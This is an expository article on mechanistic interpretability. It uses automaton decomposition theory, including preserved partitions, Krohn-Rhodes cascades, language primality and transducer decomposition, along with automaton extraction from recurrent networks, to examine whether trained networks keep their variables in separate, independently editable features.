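# What automaton decomposition shows about modular features in neural networks

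## Separate variables in a network: the assumption and the question

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. The network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations, and an automatic training process sets the constants in them (the parameters, or weights). No designer decides what a given part is for, so researchers have to take the trained network apart to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, divides this work into three steps: split the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, then test the hypothesis. The second and third steps depend on the first, which rests on the assumption that the network has parts.

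Much of the field's practice assumes that a network has a separate part for each variable it tracks. A network that reads a story, for example, might track who is speaking and what language the text is in. If it represents these two things separately, a researcher can examine or change one and ignore the other. Twenty yes-or-no variables have 2^20 combinations, a little over a million, but a researcher who can take the variables one at a time has only twenty things to understand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this property decomposability, meaning that the network's activations (the numbers it computes along the way) break down into pieces, and the meaning of each piece does not depend on the values of the others. They argue that reverse engineering needs something like it, since nobody can hold a whole model in their head. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues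 (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, make the related assumption that a network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, because otherwise it would have no separable parts to find.

It is hard to establish from a language model whether trained networks keep their variables separate, because nobody has a list of the true variables. The question is easier to study with finite-state machines, since automata theory has exact criteria for when such a machine is equivalent to several smaller machines running in parallel. Researchers can therefore train a network on a machine they know can be split this way, then look inside the network for the smaller machines.

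### A light and a door

Suppose a network receives a sequence made up of the symbols S and D. S means that someone has pressed a light switch, and D means that someone has opened the door if it was closed or closed it if it was open. After every symbol, the network must report whether the light is on and whether the door is open. It can't tell either from the latest symbol alone, so it needs a record of the earlier ones. That record is its hidden state, a vector (a list of numbers) that carries information about the sequence so far.

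A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and passes a hidden state from each step to the next. In notation close to that of *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ and $y_t = g(h_t)$. The new hidden state $h_t$ depends only on the old one and the incoming symbol $x_t$, and the output $y_t$ depends only on the new hidden state. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, instead compute a vector at each position by drawing on all the earlier positions, and each layer adds to that vector in turn. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and it serves as the hidden state.

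Suppose the hidden state has two numbers. Training might produce a code in which the first number is +1 when the light is on and −1 when it is off, and the second is +1 when the door is open and −1 when it is closed. The four possible situations then sit at the corners of a square. Training might just as well produce a turned square, where one neuron (one entry of the vector) carries the sum of those two numbers and the other carries the difference. Neither neuron then tracks the light by itself. When the first neuron is 0, the light may be on with the door closed, or off with the door open. The light is still encoded along a diagonal, because adding the two neurons cancels out the door.

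In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) define a hierarchy of senses in which a network can be modular. In the strictest sense, a network is modular only if different functions use different neurons. A looser sense allows the space to be rotated before looking for the parts. The loosest allows any invertible linear map within certain bounds, so the directions need not be at right angles.

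Many researchers call a direction like that diagonal a feature. A feature can also have more than one dimension. If a lamp has three colours, none of them closer to one than to another, representing them takes three equidistant points, which fit in a plane but not on a line. The lamp's feature is then a two-dimensional subspace (a subspace is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat region through the origin). The word "feature" has no agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three and tentatively favour a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several objects that go by the name, from single neurons to the entries of a dictionary that a second network learns. For the light and the door, it is enough to define a feature as a direction or small subspace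 that stands for one variable.

Researchers often train a linear probe to find features. They run the network on many sequences for which they know the right answer, record the hidden states, and fit a weighted sum that predicts "light on", whose weights give them a direction. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe detects correlation and can succeed on information that the rest of the network never uses. For example, if the input symbols also gave the colour of the door, which affects no output, a probe might well find the colour in the hidden state.

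An intervention tests whether the network uses a variable. The researcher edits the hidden state in the middle of a run and observes the effect. The edit may set part of the vector to zero (ablation), overwrite part of it with values from another run (patching), or add a vector along some direction (steering). Suppose the network is about to report "on, open". If overwriting the light's direction with values from a run in which the light was off makes it report "off, open", that direction matters to the output. *Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated premises of interpretability research, names three assumptions behind patching: that the edited part covers every route by which the variable acts, that the edit does not activate a dormant parallel route, and that the measured behaviour reflects the property in question.

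### Three strengths of the modularity assumption

The claim that a network keeps its variables separate can be weak or strong. In its weakest form, it means that each variable can be read separately. One probe recovers the state of the light regardless of the state of the door, and another recovers the state of the door.

A linear probe can also read the light perfectly from a joint representation, which uses four numbers instead of two, one for each combination: (1,0,0,0) for on and open, (0,1,0,0) for on and closed, (0,0,1,0) for off and open, and (0,0,0,1) for off and closed. The probe just sums the first two entries. Each new variable multiplies the size of a joint representation but only adds to the size of a factored representation, such as the two-number code. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a good linear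 readout as evidence that the information is present, but not of whether the network holds its variables jointly or separately.

A stronger claim is that the next value of the light's code depends only on the light's present code and the incoming symbol, not on the door's code. *ParaRNN* (2026) describes a recurrent network with this property by design. The matrix connecting the old hidden state to the new one is zero outside blocks along its diagonal, so each group of hidden neurons takes recurrent input only from itself. An ordinary recurrent network has a full matrix, so its architecture doesn't guarantee this separation.

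Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, give the idea a formal shape. A representation is disentangled, on their definition, if it decomposes into subspaces such that each kind of transformation of the world changes one subspace and leaves the rest alone. Their example is an object on a grid that can move sideways, move up and down, or change colour. They also show how intuition can pick the wrong variables. One might expect the rotations of an object in space to divide into three, one for each axis. But a quarter turn about one axis and then another leaves the object in a different position from the same two turns in the opposite order, so the three rotations do not form independent parts. (The definition covers only transformations that some other transformation can undo. An automaton may also have inputs like "everything off", which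 nothing undoes.)

The strongest claim is that a researcher can set the light's code to "off" in the middle of a run and the door will behave exactly as it would have, both then and afterwards. Neuroscience has long used a similar test, the double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one function and spares the other, while damage to a second part does the reverse. Saha and colleagues apply this test to artificial networks. Steering relies on the same independence. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) identifies the premise as causal separability, the assumption that concepts which do not interfere logically correspond to orthogonal directions, given a suitable way of measuring angles.

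In the joint code, a variable can be easy to read but awkward to change. Turning the light off means going from (1,0,0,0) to (0,0,1,0) if the door is open, but from (0,1,0,0) to (0,0,0,1) if it is closed. A common steering method makes the same edit in both cases, adding the average "off" state minus the average "on" state. Applied to (1,0,0,0), this gives (½, −½, ½, ½), which both probes read as "off, open", as intended. But no sequence of symbols brings the network to this state, and its training doesn't determine what it will do next.

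The direction the recipe recovers may also pick up other factors that happen to vary with the target, a more mundane weakness that *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) raises. If the light was mostly on when the door was open in the researcher's recordings, the "light" vector also partly represents whether the door is open.

Superposition is a problem for all three claims. A network in superposition stores more features than its hidden state has dimensions, in directions that are nearly but not exactly orthogonal. This causes interference, where each active feature looks like a faint activation of others, which is tolerable when few features are active at once. If a window is added to the light and the door but the hidden state still has only two numbers, the three directions cannot all be at right angles, so editing one variable also changes another.

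### Automata that split

An automaton is a machine with finitely many states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. The light and the door together form an automaton with four states. For example, S takes it from "on, open" to "off, open", and D takes it from "on, open" to "on, closed". The light and the door also form two smaller automata. One has the states "on" and "off", flips at S and stays the same at D. The other has the states "open" and "closed", flips at D and stays the same at S. These two automata are a parallel decomposition of the larger one because both receive the whole input, neither one's next state depends on the other's current state, and their states together give the state of the whole.

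Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, use a similar example, an agent on a grid whose horizontal and vertical positions belong to separate machines. Their machines are transducers, automata that also produce outputs and may involve chance. They observe that composing small transducers into a large one is well understood, and they address the inverse problem of recovering simple pieces from a large model that looks entangled.

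If the light switch is wired through a contact on the door frame, it works only while the door is open. The door's automaton still runs by itself, but the light's automaton needs the door's state to process each S. This is a cascade decomposition, in which later components may read the state of earlier ones. If the door also locks while the light is on, each variable depends on the other, and dividing the machine into a light and a door gives neither a parallel decomposition nor a cascade. There is an exact test for whether a less obvious division of the four states would give either one.

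Researchers can also obtain an automaton from a trained network. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* does this by counting each hidden state the network reaches as a state of the automaton, following every input symbol from each state to find the transitions, and taking the labels from the network's outputs. Histories that lead to the same hidden vector count as one state, because the network will respond identically to any further input. The extracted automaton is a compact description of the network's behaviour.

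### The chain of inference

An argument from automata to modular features in large language models depends on five claims, and each can be false even if the one before it is true.

1. The data source splits into parts. The parts need not show in the data. Shai and colleagues consider sources in which every combination of hidden parts appears as a single arbitrary token, and what they require is conditional independence: once the observed token is known, the state of each part updates without reference to the others.

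2. The automaton that describes the network's behaviour splits. Let the light and the door be as independent as before, but ask the network only whether exactly one of the statements "the light is on" and "the door is open" is true. Two states now suffice, and both symbols flip between them. The source has two parts, and the automaton for the task has nothing left to divide.

3. The hidden state splits. A network that reports on the light and the door without error may use the factored code or the joint one, and its outputs will be the same.

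4. The computation that updates the hidden state splits. Keep the tidy code in two numbers, but let the network compute each new state through eight intermediate neurons, one for every combination of light, door and symbol. The light's next value still depends on the light alone, so patching works as hoped. The machinery, though, is a joint look-up table, and removing one neuron can stop the switch from turning the light off when the door is open and leave it working when the door is closed. Bushnaq and colleagues see a gap of this kind in the field at large, which has uncovered much structure in activations and little about how parameters and nonlinearities compute with them.

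5. The same holds in large pretrained models. Here the list of variables is missing, and a probe can look only for a concept that someone has already thought of. Shai and colleagues expect the pressure towards splitting to be extreme in such models, since no hidden state of practical width could hold a joint code for everything in the training text. That is an argument from cost, and superposition is another way of economising.

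Inferring that a source splits because the hidden state does is no safer than the reverse. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) examines when an observer can follow a system by tracking its components separately. Suppose an observer knows that the light is off and the door is closed, then hears a click that could be either the switch or the latch. The light is now on with probability one half, and the door is open with probability one half, but they cannot both have changed. Two separate records of these probabilities lose that last fact and imply a probability of one quarter that both changed. A network could still keep two separate records, but it would be less accurate.

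## When an automaton splits into independent parts

In the machine made up of a light and a door, someone who tracks only the light can always predict what it will do next. Someone who tracks only whether the machine is in the state "on, open" can't always predict whether it will be in that state next, because when D arrives in some other state, the machine may or may not enter "on, open". So only some ways of forgetting part of a machine's state leave a smaller machine that runs by itself.

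Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns built a test on this distinction in the 1960s. It uses only the automaton's states and transitions, not its outputs. A partition divides the states into blocks so that each state lies in exactly one block. The partition is preserved if, for every input symbol, any two states in the same block move to states that also share a block. The blocks then serve as the states of a smaller automaton. Zimmermann (2020), in *On Krohn-Rhodes Theory for Semiautomata*, calls such partitions admissible.

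Every automaton has two trivial preserved partitions. One puts all the states in a single block, and the other gives each state its own block. An automaton has a parallel decomposition if it has two non-trivial preserved partitions that together distinguish every state, meaning that no two states share a block in both. The two smaller automata, whose states are the blocks, can then run side by side on the same input, and their current blocks together identify the state of the original automaton. Conversely, if an automaton splits into two parallel components and each of its states corresponds to just one pair of component states, then grouping its states by the state of either component gives a preserved partition. This is because each component's next state depends only on its own current state and the input.

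### Two counters and two bits

A counter modulo 6 has the states 0 to 5 and one input symbol, a tick, which adds 1 and takes 5 back to 0. Grouping the states by parity gives the blocks {0, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 5}. Each tick takes either block to the other, so ticks preserve this partition, and its automaton is a counter modulo 2. Grouping the states by remainder on division by 3 gives the blocks {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. Ticks cycle through these blocks in order, so they form a counter modulo 3. Each parity block shares exactly one state with each remainder block (3, for example, is the only odd state with remainder 0), so the two smaller counters together determine the count modulo 6.

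Every preserved partition of a counter modulo n groups the states by their remainder on division by some divisor of n. If a preserved partition puts two states that lie k apart in one block, then after a tick both have moved on by one and still share a block. Repeated ticks show that every pair of states k apart shares a block. Going round the counter in steps of k then links all the states whose distance is a multiple of the greatest common divisor of k and n, which is a divisor of n.

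A counter modulo 8 has no parallel decomposition. It has two non-trivial preserved partitions, which group states by remainder modulo 2 and modulo 4, because 2 and 4 are the only divisors of 8 besides 1 and 8. The remainder modulo 4 determines the remainder modulo 2, so the preserved partitions form a chain in which each refines the one before. Combining two partitions in a chain distinguishes no more states than the finer one does alone. States 0 and 4, for example, share a block in both non-trivial partitions.

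Even with spare states, no number of smaller machines running in parallel can count modulo 8. A machine with fewer than eight states that receives only ticks ends up in a cycle of at most seven steps. Several such machines in parallel repeat after the least common multiple of their cycle lengths. Because 8 is a power of a prime, it divides that multiple only if it divides one of the cycle lengths, which are all less than 8.

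Three partitions of the light and door machine's states are preserved. One groups the states by light, and another groups them by door. The third groups them by whether exactly one of the statements "the light is on" and "the door is open" is true, which is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two bits. This partition is preserved because S and D both flip the XOR. Any two of the three partitions together distinguish all four states. For example, if the light is on and exactly one statement is true, the door must be closed. So the machine splits into light and door, into light and XOR, or into door and XOR, and the test can't be used to choose between these pairs because all three pass it.

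The input symbols sometimes make one split look more natural than the others. If the only symbols are S and D, then D doesn't change the light and S doesn't change the door, but both change the XOR, so the light and the door look like the natural parts. Now suppose the symbols are S and a new symbol B, which flips both bits. B doesn't change the XOR and S doesn't change the door, but both change the light, so the natural parts look like the door and the XOR. With all three symbols, each variable is changed by two symbols and unaffected by the third, so no split looks more natural. Zimmermann works through this symmetric case, with a fourth symbol that changes nothing, under its algebraic name, the Klein four-group. Zimmermann's construction fixes one partition and then picks representatives to build the second, and a different choice of representative yields a different second variable.

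The light is the same variable in both decompositions, but the effect of changing only the light depends on which component it is paired with. Suppose the machine is in "on, open" and a researcher switches the light off while holding the other component fixed. If the other component is the door, the machine moves to "off, open". If it is the XOR, which is false when the light is on and the door is open, the door must close to keep it false, so the machine moves to "off, closed".

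The choice also affects what a linear probe can detect. If a network stores the light as one number, +1 or −1, and the XOR as another, the four situations again sit at the corners of a square, but the two with the door open are now at opposite corners. No weighted sum of the two numbers separates them from the other two. The network would hold two independent variables and track the door perfectly, but a researcher using a linear probe to look for the door would conclude that the network had no such feature.

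### Every automaton has a cascade

If the two components of a cascade decomposition are in states p and q and the symbol a arrives, then

$$(p, q) \mapsto \big(\delta_1(p, a),\; \delta_2(q, (p, a))\big),$$

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the transition rules of the two components. One preserved partition is enough to build such a cascade. The first component tracks the block, and the second tracks the position within the block, for which it needs only as many states as the largest block has. If the positions themselves form a preserved partition, the second component no longer needs to read the first, and the cascade reduces to a parallel decomposition.

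The counter modulo 8 has no parallel decomposition, but it can be built as a cascade of three counters modulo 2, one for each digit of a binary number. *Effective Theories for Circuits and Automata* (DeDeo, 2011) shows the two-digit version, which counts modulo 4. The first counter flips at every tick. The second flips only when the first is about to go from 1 back to 0, which carries the digit. Adding a third counter that flips when both earlier ones are at 1 extends the cascade to count modulo 8.

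The test also applies to the two wirings of the light and the door from the previous section. When the switch works only while the door is open, grouping the states by door position gives the only non-trivial preserved partition, so the machine has a cascade decomposition but no parallel one. If the door also locks while the light is on, no symbol leads into or out of the state "on, closed", because the switch is dead and the door is locked. Among the other three states, S swaps "on, open" with "off, open", and D swaps "off, open" with "off, closed". If any two of these three share a block, the swaps force the third into it too. The machine therefore has only trivial preserved partitions on these three states, so no relabelling will divide them into a light-like part and a door-like part.

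A cascade can still reproduce this machine if it has more combinations of component states than the machine has states. The first component records whether the number of symbols so far is even or odd. The second is a dial with three positions, one for each state of the machine. S leaves the dial where it is, and D turns it by one position, forwards or backwards depending on the first component. When the count is even, the dial shows the machine's state. When it is odd, the machine is in the state that S would reach from the dial's position. The cascade has six combinations for three states, and its first component records information that the machine's state does not determine.

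Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that a cascade built from two kinds of basic component can reproduce any finite automaton. The first is the flip-flop, which has two states and whose inputs either set it to one of them or leave it unchanged. The second has the elements of a simple group as its states, and each input multiplies the current state by an element of that group. A simple group is one that cannot be broken down into smaller groups, such as the counters modulo 2, 3 or 5. "Reproduce" means that each state of the original corresponds to one or more combinations of component states, and that the transitions agree.

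The theorem requires little of an automaton, as the first step of the proof shows. Zimmermann begins with a component that tracks one state that an n-state machine is not in. If a symbol rearranges the states, the excluded state moves with the others. If a symbol sends two states to the same place, at least one state has nothing sent to it, and the component can reset to that state regardless of what it held before. A second component picks out the actual state from the remaining n − 1, and the construction repeats. In Zimmermann's worked example, the original machine has five states, one symbol moves them in a circle, and the intermediate machine has twenty states. Because 5 is prime, the circular movement preserves no non-trivial partition. The automaton therefore has no parts in the sense of the partition test, though like every automaton it has a Krohn-Rhodes cascade.

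The parts of such a cascade need not be variables of the original machine. DeDeo decomposes an eight-state automaton built from XOR gates and finds that its top level counts modulo 3 on one symbol and resets on the other. The three states at this level stand for overlapping sets of the original states. Two of the original states belong to all three sets, so knowing that the machine is in one of them does not reveal the state of the top level.

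Every automaton has a cascade decomposition, so the existence of one is no evidence of modularity. A particular cascade may still be informative, depending on how large its components are, how many combinations of their states go unused or duplicate one another, and how much the later components depend on the earlier ones. The theorem also limits which groups can occur. For example, no cascade of counters modulo 3 can produce a counter modulo 2.

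The dependence between parts can be the most interesting thing in a cascade. Dehghani (2026), in *Algebraic Emergence of Effective Theories in Canonical Recurrent Motifs of Biological Neuronal Networks*, studies finite models of two circuits common in the brain and compares ways of connecting them. One circuit, with four states, scales activity by the total activity around it. The other, with eight states, selects a winner between two competing groups of neurons. When the winner determines the scaling, a sequence of two inputs produces a cycle in which both circuits' states change together, although no single input produces a cycle. The uncoupled pair has no such joint cycle. The models are hand-built, not trained, but they illustrate how describing the two circuits separately can leave out what the coupled system does.

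### How often an automaton splits by accident

A rough count shows that the size of the parts also matters for parallel decompositions. Suppose an automaton has n states and two input symbols, and every transition is chosen at random. If each symbol sends two states to the same successor, the partition that merges just those two states is preserved. There are about n²/2 pairs of states, and each pair has a 1/n² chance of matching in this way, so the average automaton has about half a matching pair. For large n, about 9% of automata have at least two matching pairs, which give two preserved partitions that together distinguish every state. These automata therefore have a parallel decomposition, but each part is only one state smaller than the whole.

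A more even split is far less likely. Suppose n is 20 and the states are partitioned into two blocks of ten. For the partition to be preserved, each symbol must send all ten states of a block to the same side, which has a probability of 2⁻⁹. With two blocks and two symbols, the probability is 2⁻³⁶. There are 92,378 such partitions, so a million random automata would have about 1.3 preserved ones on average. Useful tasks are not random draws, so we can't use this count to estimate how many of them split. But it does mean that a decomposition into much smaller parts is unlikely to be a coincidence, while one that saves a single state may easily be.

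### Splitting the language

Computer scientists have also studied decomposing an automaton by what it accepts instead of by its states. Some states are designated as accepting, and the automaton accepts a word (a finite sequence of symbols) if the word takes it from its starting state to one of them. The set of accepted words is the automaton's language. The automaton is composite if there are smaller automata such that a word belongs to the language exactly when all of them accept it, and prime otherwise. "Smaller" means having fewer states than the smallest automaton for the whole language.

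The automaton that accepts words whose length is a multiple of 6 is composite, because a length is a multiple of 6 exactly when it is a multiple of both 2 and 3. The automaton for multiples of 8 is prime. Any automaton with at most seven states has a cycle length that divides 420, so it is in the same state after 420 symbols as after 840. If it accepts every word whose length is a multiple of 8, it accepts words of length 840, and therefore also words of length 420, which is not a multiple of 8. A word that every such smaller automaton wrongly accepts is called a primality witness.

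The two kinds of decomposition differ for the language that contains only the word ab, whose automaton fails the partition test but is still composite. The automaton has four states: the start, "seen a", the accepting state, and a dead state for inputs that can no longer become ab. It fails the test because every non-trivial preserved partition puts the accepting state and the dead state in one block. It is composite because ab is the only word accepted by both of two smaller, three-state automata. One accepts any number of a's followed by a single b, and the other accepts a single a followed by any number of b's. The partition test misses this decomposition because it allows only one combination of the smaller automata's states for each state of the original, and here four combinations correspond to the dead state.

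This decomposition replaces a four-state automaton with two three-state automata, which hardly makes it easier to understand. The language that contains only aa can't be decomposed even into automata of that size. In an automaton with three states or fewer, the state reached after aa must lie on a cycle of at most three steps, so any such automaton that accepts aa also accepts a word of eight a's.

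In *Decomposing Finite Languages*, Spenner (2023) gives a complete criterion for when the smallest automaton for a language with finitely many words is prime. It is prime exactly when its states form a single line, each reachable from all the earlier ones, and one of two further conditions holds. The first is that some word of maximum length consists of a single repeated letter, as aa does. The second is that the language contains every prefix of its words and has a word of maximum length that still has an accepted continuation no matter which stretch before its last letter is cut out. A computer can check the criterion with very little memory. Earlier work covered automata with one input symbol and automata in which every symbol permutes the states.

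The general problem is much harder. Kupferman and Mosheiff, who introduced it in 2015, showed that an algorithm can decide whether an automaton is prime using memory exponential in its size (the class ExpSpace). Their lower bound was very weak. *Deciding DFA-Primality is NP-Hard* (Spenner, 2026) was the first paper to improve it, showing that the problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. This lower bound is still far from the ExpSpace upper bound.

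Given a logical formula that consists of several clauses, the proof constructs an automaton that is prime exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. A string of zeros and ones encodes an assignment. When the string repeats, the automaton checks one clause on each further copy and rejects as soon as a clause fails. The automaton also rejects one particular word that contains the string only once. If the assignment satisfies every clause, the automaton accepts the same word with enough copies of the string in place of one. No set of smaller automata can reproduce this difference, so the automaton is prime. If no assignment satisfies every clause, the automaton rejects all such repetitions as well, and it is composite. A fast method for deciding primality would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, for which no fast method is known.

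The partition test takes little computation by comparison. It puts a pair of states in the same block, follows the transitions to see which other states must then share a block, and repeats this for every pair. An automaton has a parallel decomposition in the sense of the test unless one non-trivial preserved partition refines all the others, or no non-trivial one exists. A researcher with an extracted automaton can therefore easily check whether its states split, but may have no efficient way to check whether its language does. Knowing whether the language splits might not help much anyway. Spenner notes that the parts in the 2026 proof are mostly just one state smaller than the original, and that much smaller parts might be more relevant in practice.

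### Machines with random outputs

A language model's training text does not come from a deterministic counter, so the theory has to allow for chance. A transducer does this with a table that gives, for each input x and memory state r, the joint probability of each output y and next memory state r′. Boyd and colleagues compose two transducers by letting the second read both the input and the output of the first. The probability of a joint step is then the product of the two transducers' probabilities. The cascade is a special case of this composition, in which the first transducer outputs its own memory state.

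The gridworld example has four actions: up, down, left and right. One transducer tracks the agent's horizontal position, which changes by one on "left" or "right" unless a wall blocks the move. It ignores the other two actions. A second transducer does the same for the vertical position. These two run in parallel, and a third takes both positions as input and outputs a reward, which may depend on where the agent has been. The partition test also separates the two positions, since the columns of the grid form one preserved partition and the rows form another. If an obstacle occupied the middle square of a 3 × 3 grid, neither partition would be preserved. For example, whether the agent could move right from the left-hand column would depend on its row.

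To go in the other direction, from a large process to its components, Boyd and colleagues start with a list of observable variables and a list of latent ones (the candidates for memory). They need to know whether some variables X could be the inputs of a transducer with memory R and outputs Y. For this they define a quantity called intransducibility:

$$f(X \Rrightarrow Y \mid R) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} I\big[P_t \,;\, F_t \,\big|\, R_t, N_t\big]$$

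I is mutual information, which measures how much one set of variables reveals about another. P_t is all inputs, outputs and memory states before step t, F_t is the outputs from step t on and the memory states after it, R_t is the memory state at step t, and N_t is the inputs from step t on. Each term measures how much the past reveals about future memory and outputs beyond what the present memory and coming inputs already reveal. In a real transducer, the past can affect the future only through the memory, so the sum is zero. Boyd and colleagues prove that only real transducers have a sum of zero. If the proposed memory recorded only the state of the door but the output gave the state of the light, past outputs would reveal the state of the light, and the sum would be positive.

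Often there is no list of latent variables. Boyd and colleagues then use acausality, which measures how much past outputs reveal about future inputs once the past inputs are known:

$$AC[X \Rrightarrow Y] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} I\big[\overleftarrow{Y}_t \,;\, \overrightarrow{X}_t \,\big|\, \overleftarrow{X}_t\big]$$

Left arrows mark the past, and right arrows mark the present and future. Suppose X is a series of coin tosses and Y repeats each toss one step later. The acausality is zero when X is the input. If Y is the input and X is treated as the output, X always contains the next toss before Y does, which adds one bit to the acausality at almost every step. So Y can depend on X through some memory, but not the reverse.

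The decomposition algorithm finds the smallest set of variables that can serve as the output of a transducer driven by the rest, removes it and repeats the process on what remains. Boyd and colleagues apply it to an imaginary Mars rover. The algorithm first removes the camera image and the rover's position together. It can't remove the battery or the temperature separately, because the heater draws on the battery and the battery's efficiency depends on the temperature, so it removes both as one module that can't be divided further. The weather, which the rover's commands don't affect, forms another module. When several sets tie for smallest, choosing a different one can produce a different decomposition of the same process.

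The method takes several processes that someone has already named and finds which depend on which, whereas the Krohn-Rhodes theorem breaks a single process into elementary pieces. The method is therefore useful for checking a proposed set of variables but not for choosing one. Given the light and the XOR as variables, it would classify them as separate modules, just as it would the light and the door. Both measures require probabilities over long histories, which can be impossible to compute, and the framework covers only networks of transducers without feedback. The paper has no empirical case studies, so how well the method would work on a trained model is still unknown.

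### From the automaton to the network

An automaton specifies which histories are equivalent and how one class of histories leads to the next, but not how a network should encode those classes. For example, a network can count modulo 6 in two dimensions by placing the six states at the corners of a regular hexagon and rotating it by 60 degrees at each tick. Even and odd states alternate around the hexagon, so no line separates them, and neither the parity nor the remainder modulo 3 has a direction of its own. A factored code for the same automaton needs three dimensions, one for the parity and two for the remainder modulo 3. That is one more than the hexagon uses, but three fewer than a joint code with a dimension for each state.

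The preserved partitions exist whichever of these codes the network uses. One can always sort the hidden vectors into even and odd, and each tick will take every vector in one group to a vector in the other. This requires only that the network count correctly, so it isn't evidence that parity occupies a subspace or that one can edit parity without changing the remainder modulo 3.

A negative result carries over to the network more directly. Suppose a network counts modulo 8 without error and reaches only finitely many hidden states. Suppose also that its hidden state has two parts, each of which updates from only the input and its own previous value. Each part is then an automaton, and by the argument about cycle lengths, at least one of them must have a cycle whose length is a multiple of 8. A researcher who finds two apparently independent modules in such a network has therefore either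 overlooked a dependence between them or found a module with at least eight states.

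## Networks trained on known automata: behaviour against internal code

The partition test requires an automaton that describes the trained network. It is safer to extract one from the network itself than to use the one that generated the training data, because networks don't always learn that automaton exactly. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, trained a recurrent network to recognise simple email addresses until it made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Using their extraction method, they found within seconds that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. However, an extracted automaton describes the network's behaviour, and two networks with the same behaviour can encode it very differently.

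### Extraction by queries and by merging

Weiss and colleagues used L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a given word. An equivalence query compares a proposed automaton with the network and returns a word on which they disagree, if there is one.

Suppose a network reads the symbols S and D, starting with the light off and the door closed, and accepts a word if the light is off and the door closed at the end. It accepts the empty word and rejects both S and D, so S and D might lead to the same state. But when L* appends S to each, the network accepts SS and rejects DS, so S and D must lead to different states. Similar comparisons distinguish SD from the empty word, S and D, and every other word behaves like one of these four. L* therefore proposes a four-state automaton. It gives two words separate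 states only if the network accepts one and rejects the other after some continuation is added to both, so the automata it proposes are always minimal, meaning that no automaton with fewer states accepts the same words.

Nobody can check an automaton against a network on every possible word, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the equivalence query in L*. They divide the space of hidden states into regions, starting with a single one, and treat the regions as the states of a second, rougher automaton. They then run the network on a word that this automaton and the automaton from L* classify differently. The word is a counterexample if the automaton from L* was wrong, and if the rougher one was wrong, they split one of its regions. The process stops when the two automata agree or time runs out, but agreement doesn't guarantee that they match the network.

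This method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds from each network trained on the seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark of small automata. In 36 of 54 further experiments with random automata, it recovered exactly the language the network was trained on.

Other methods start from the hidden states. An early one cuts each dimension of the hidden state into equal intervals and treats each resulting box as a state. When Weiss and colleagues tried it with two intervals per dimension, even their smallest networks had 2^50 boxes. The method often produced more than 60,000 states for networks trained on ten-state automata, and it hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

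Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, avoided this explosion by starting with a small set of strings. They built a tree with one state for each prefix of each string. They then merged two states if the network's output was the same at both and the hidden vectors pointed in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.99). Merging creates loops, so the automaton can process strings longer than any in the tree. Finally, they minimised the automaton by merging any remaining states that led to the same outputs for every continuation. With 300 strings, the method found the correct automaton for six of the seven Tomita languages in every run and for the other in three of five runs.

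The fifth Tomita language contains the words with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. Its automaton is the light and door machine with a in place of S and b in place of D. So the four-state automaton that Merrill and Tsilivis extracted from a network with a 100-dimensional hidden state has a parallel decomposition. We can't tell from this whether the network had one direction for each parity, because the merging step checks which hidden vectors nearly coincide, but not how the resulting four groups lie relative to each other.

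### Three codes for the counter modulo 6

Each behaviour has only one minimal automaton, apart from the names of the states. Two networks that always give the same answers therefore yield the same automaton after minimisation, even if they work differently inside.

The counter modulo 6 can illustrate how much this leaves out. The following example is an invented illustration, not the result of an experiment. Three networks each receive a series of ticks. After every tick, they give each number from 0 to 5 a score, which is a weighted sum of the hidden state, and report the number with the highest score. They use different codes:

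- The first network has one coordinate for each number. The coordinate for the current count is 1 and the others are 0. These six points are all the same distance apart and form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle or tetrahedron. Since the coordinates always add up to 1, the points span five dimensions.
- The second network uses three dimensions. One holds a sign, +1 for even and −1 for odd. The other two hold a corner of a triangle, which represents the remainder modulo 3. A tick flips the sign and turns the triangle by 120 degrees.
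- The third network uses the two-dimensional hexagon from the previous section, which a tick turns by 60 degrees.

None of the three networks ever makes a mistake, so L* gets the same answers from each. The merging method finds six groups of hidden vectors in each network, with the same transitions between them. Both methods therefore return the same six-state automaton for every network, and it splits into a counter modulo 2 and a counter modulo 3. But only the second network stores these two counters as separate components.

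Steering the networks reveals the difference. Suppose the count is 3 and a researcher wants to make it even without changing its remainder modulo 3. The result should be 0. The usual method adds the average even state minus the average odd state. In the second network, this flips the sign, leaves the triangle unchanged, and produces exactly the code for 0.

The recipe does nothing in the hexagon, because the three even corners and the three odd corners both average to the centre, and the difference between the averages is zero. For the same reason, no linear probe can read parity from the hexagon. The same is true of the remainder modulo 3, because numbers with the same remainder sit at opposite corners, and every such pair also averages to the centre. A researcher could still turn 3 into 0 by rotating the hexagon by 180 degrees, but this changes the whole hidden state rather than a component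 of it.

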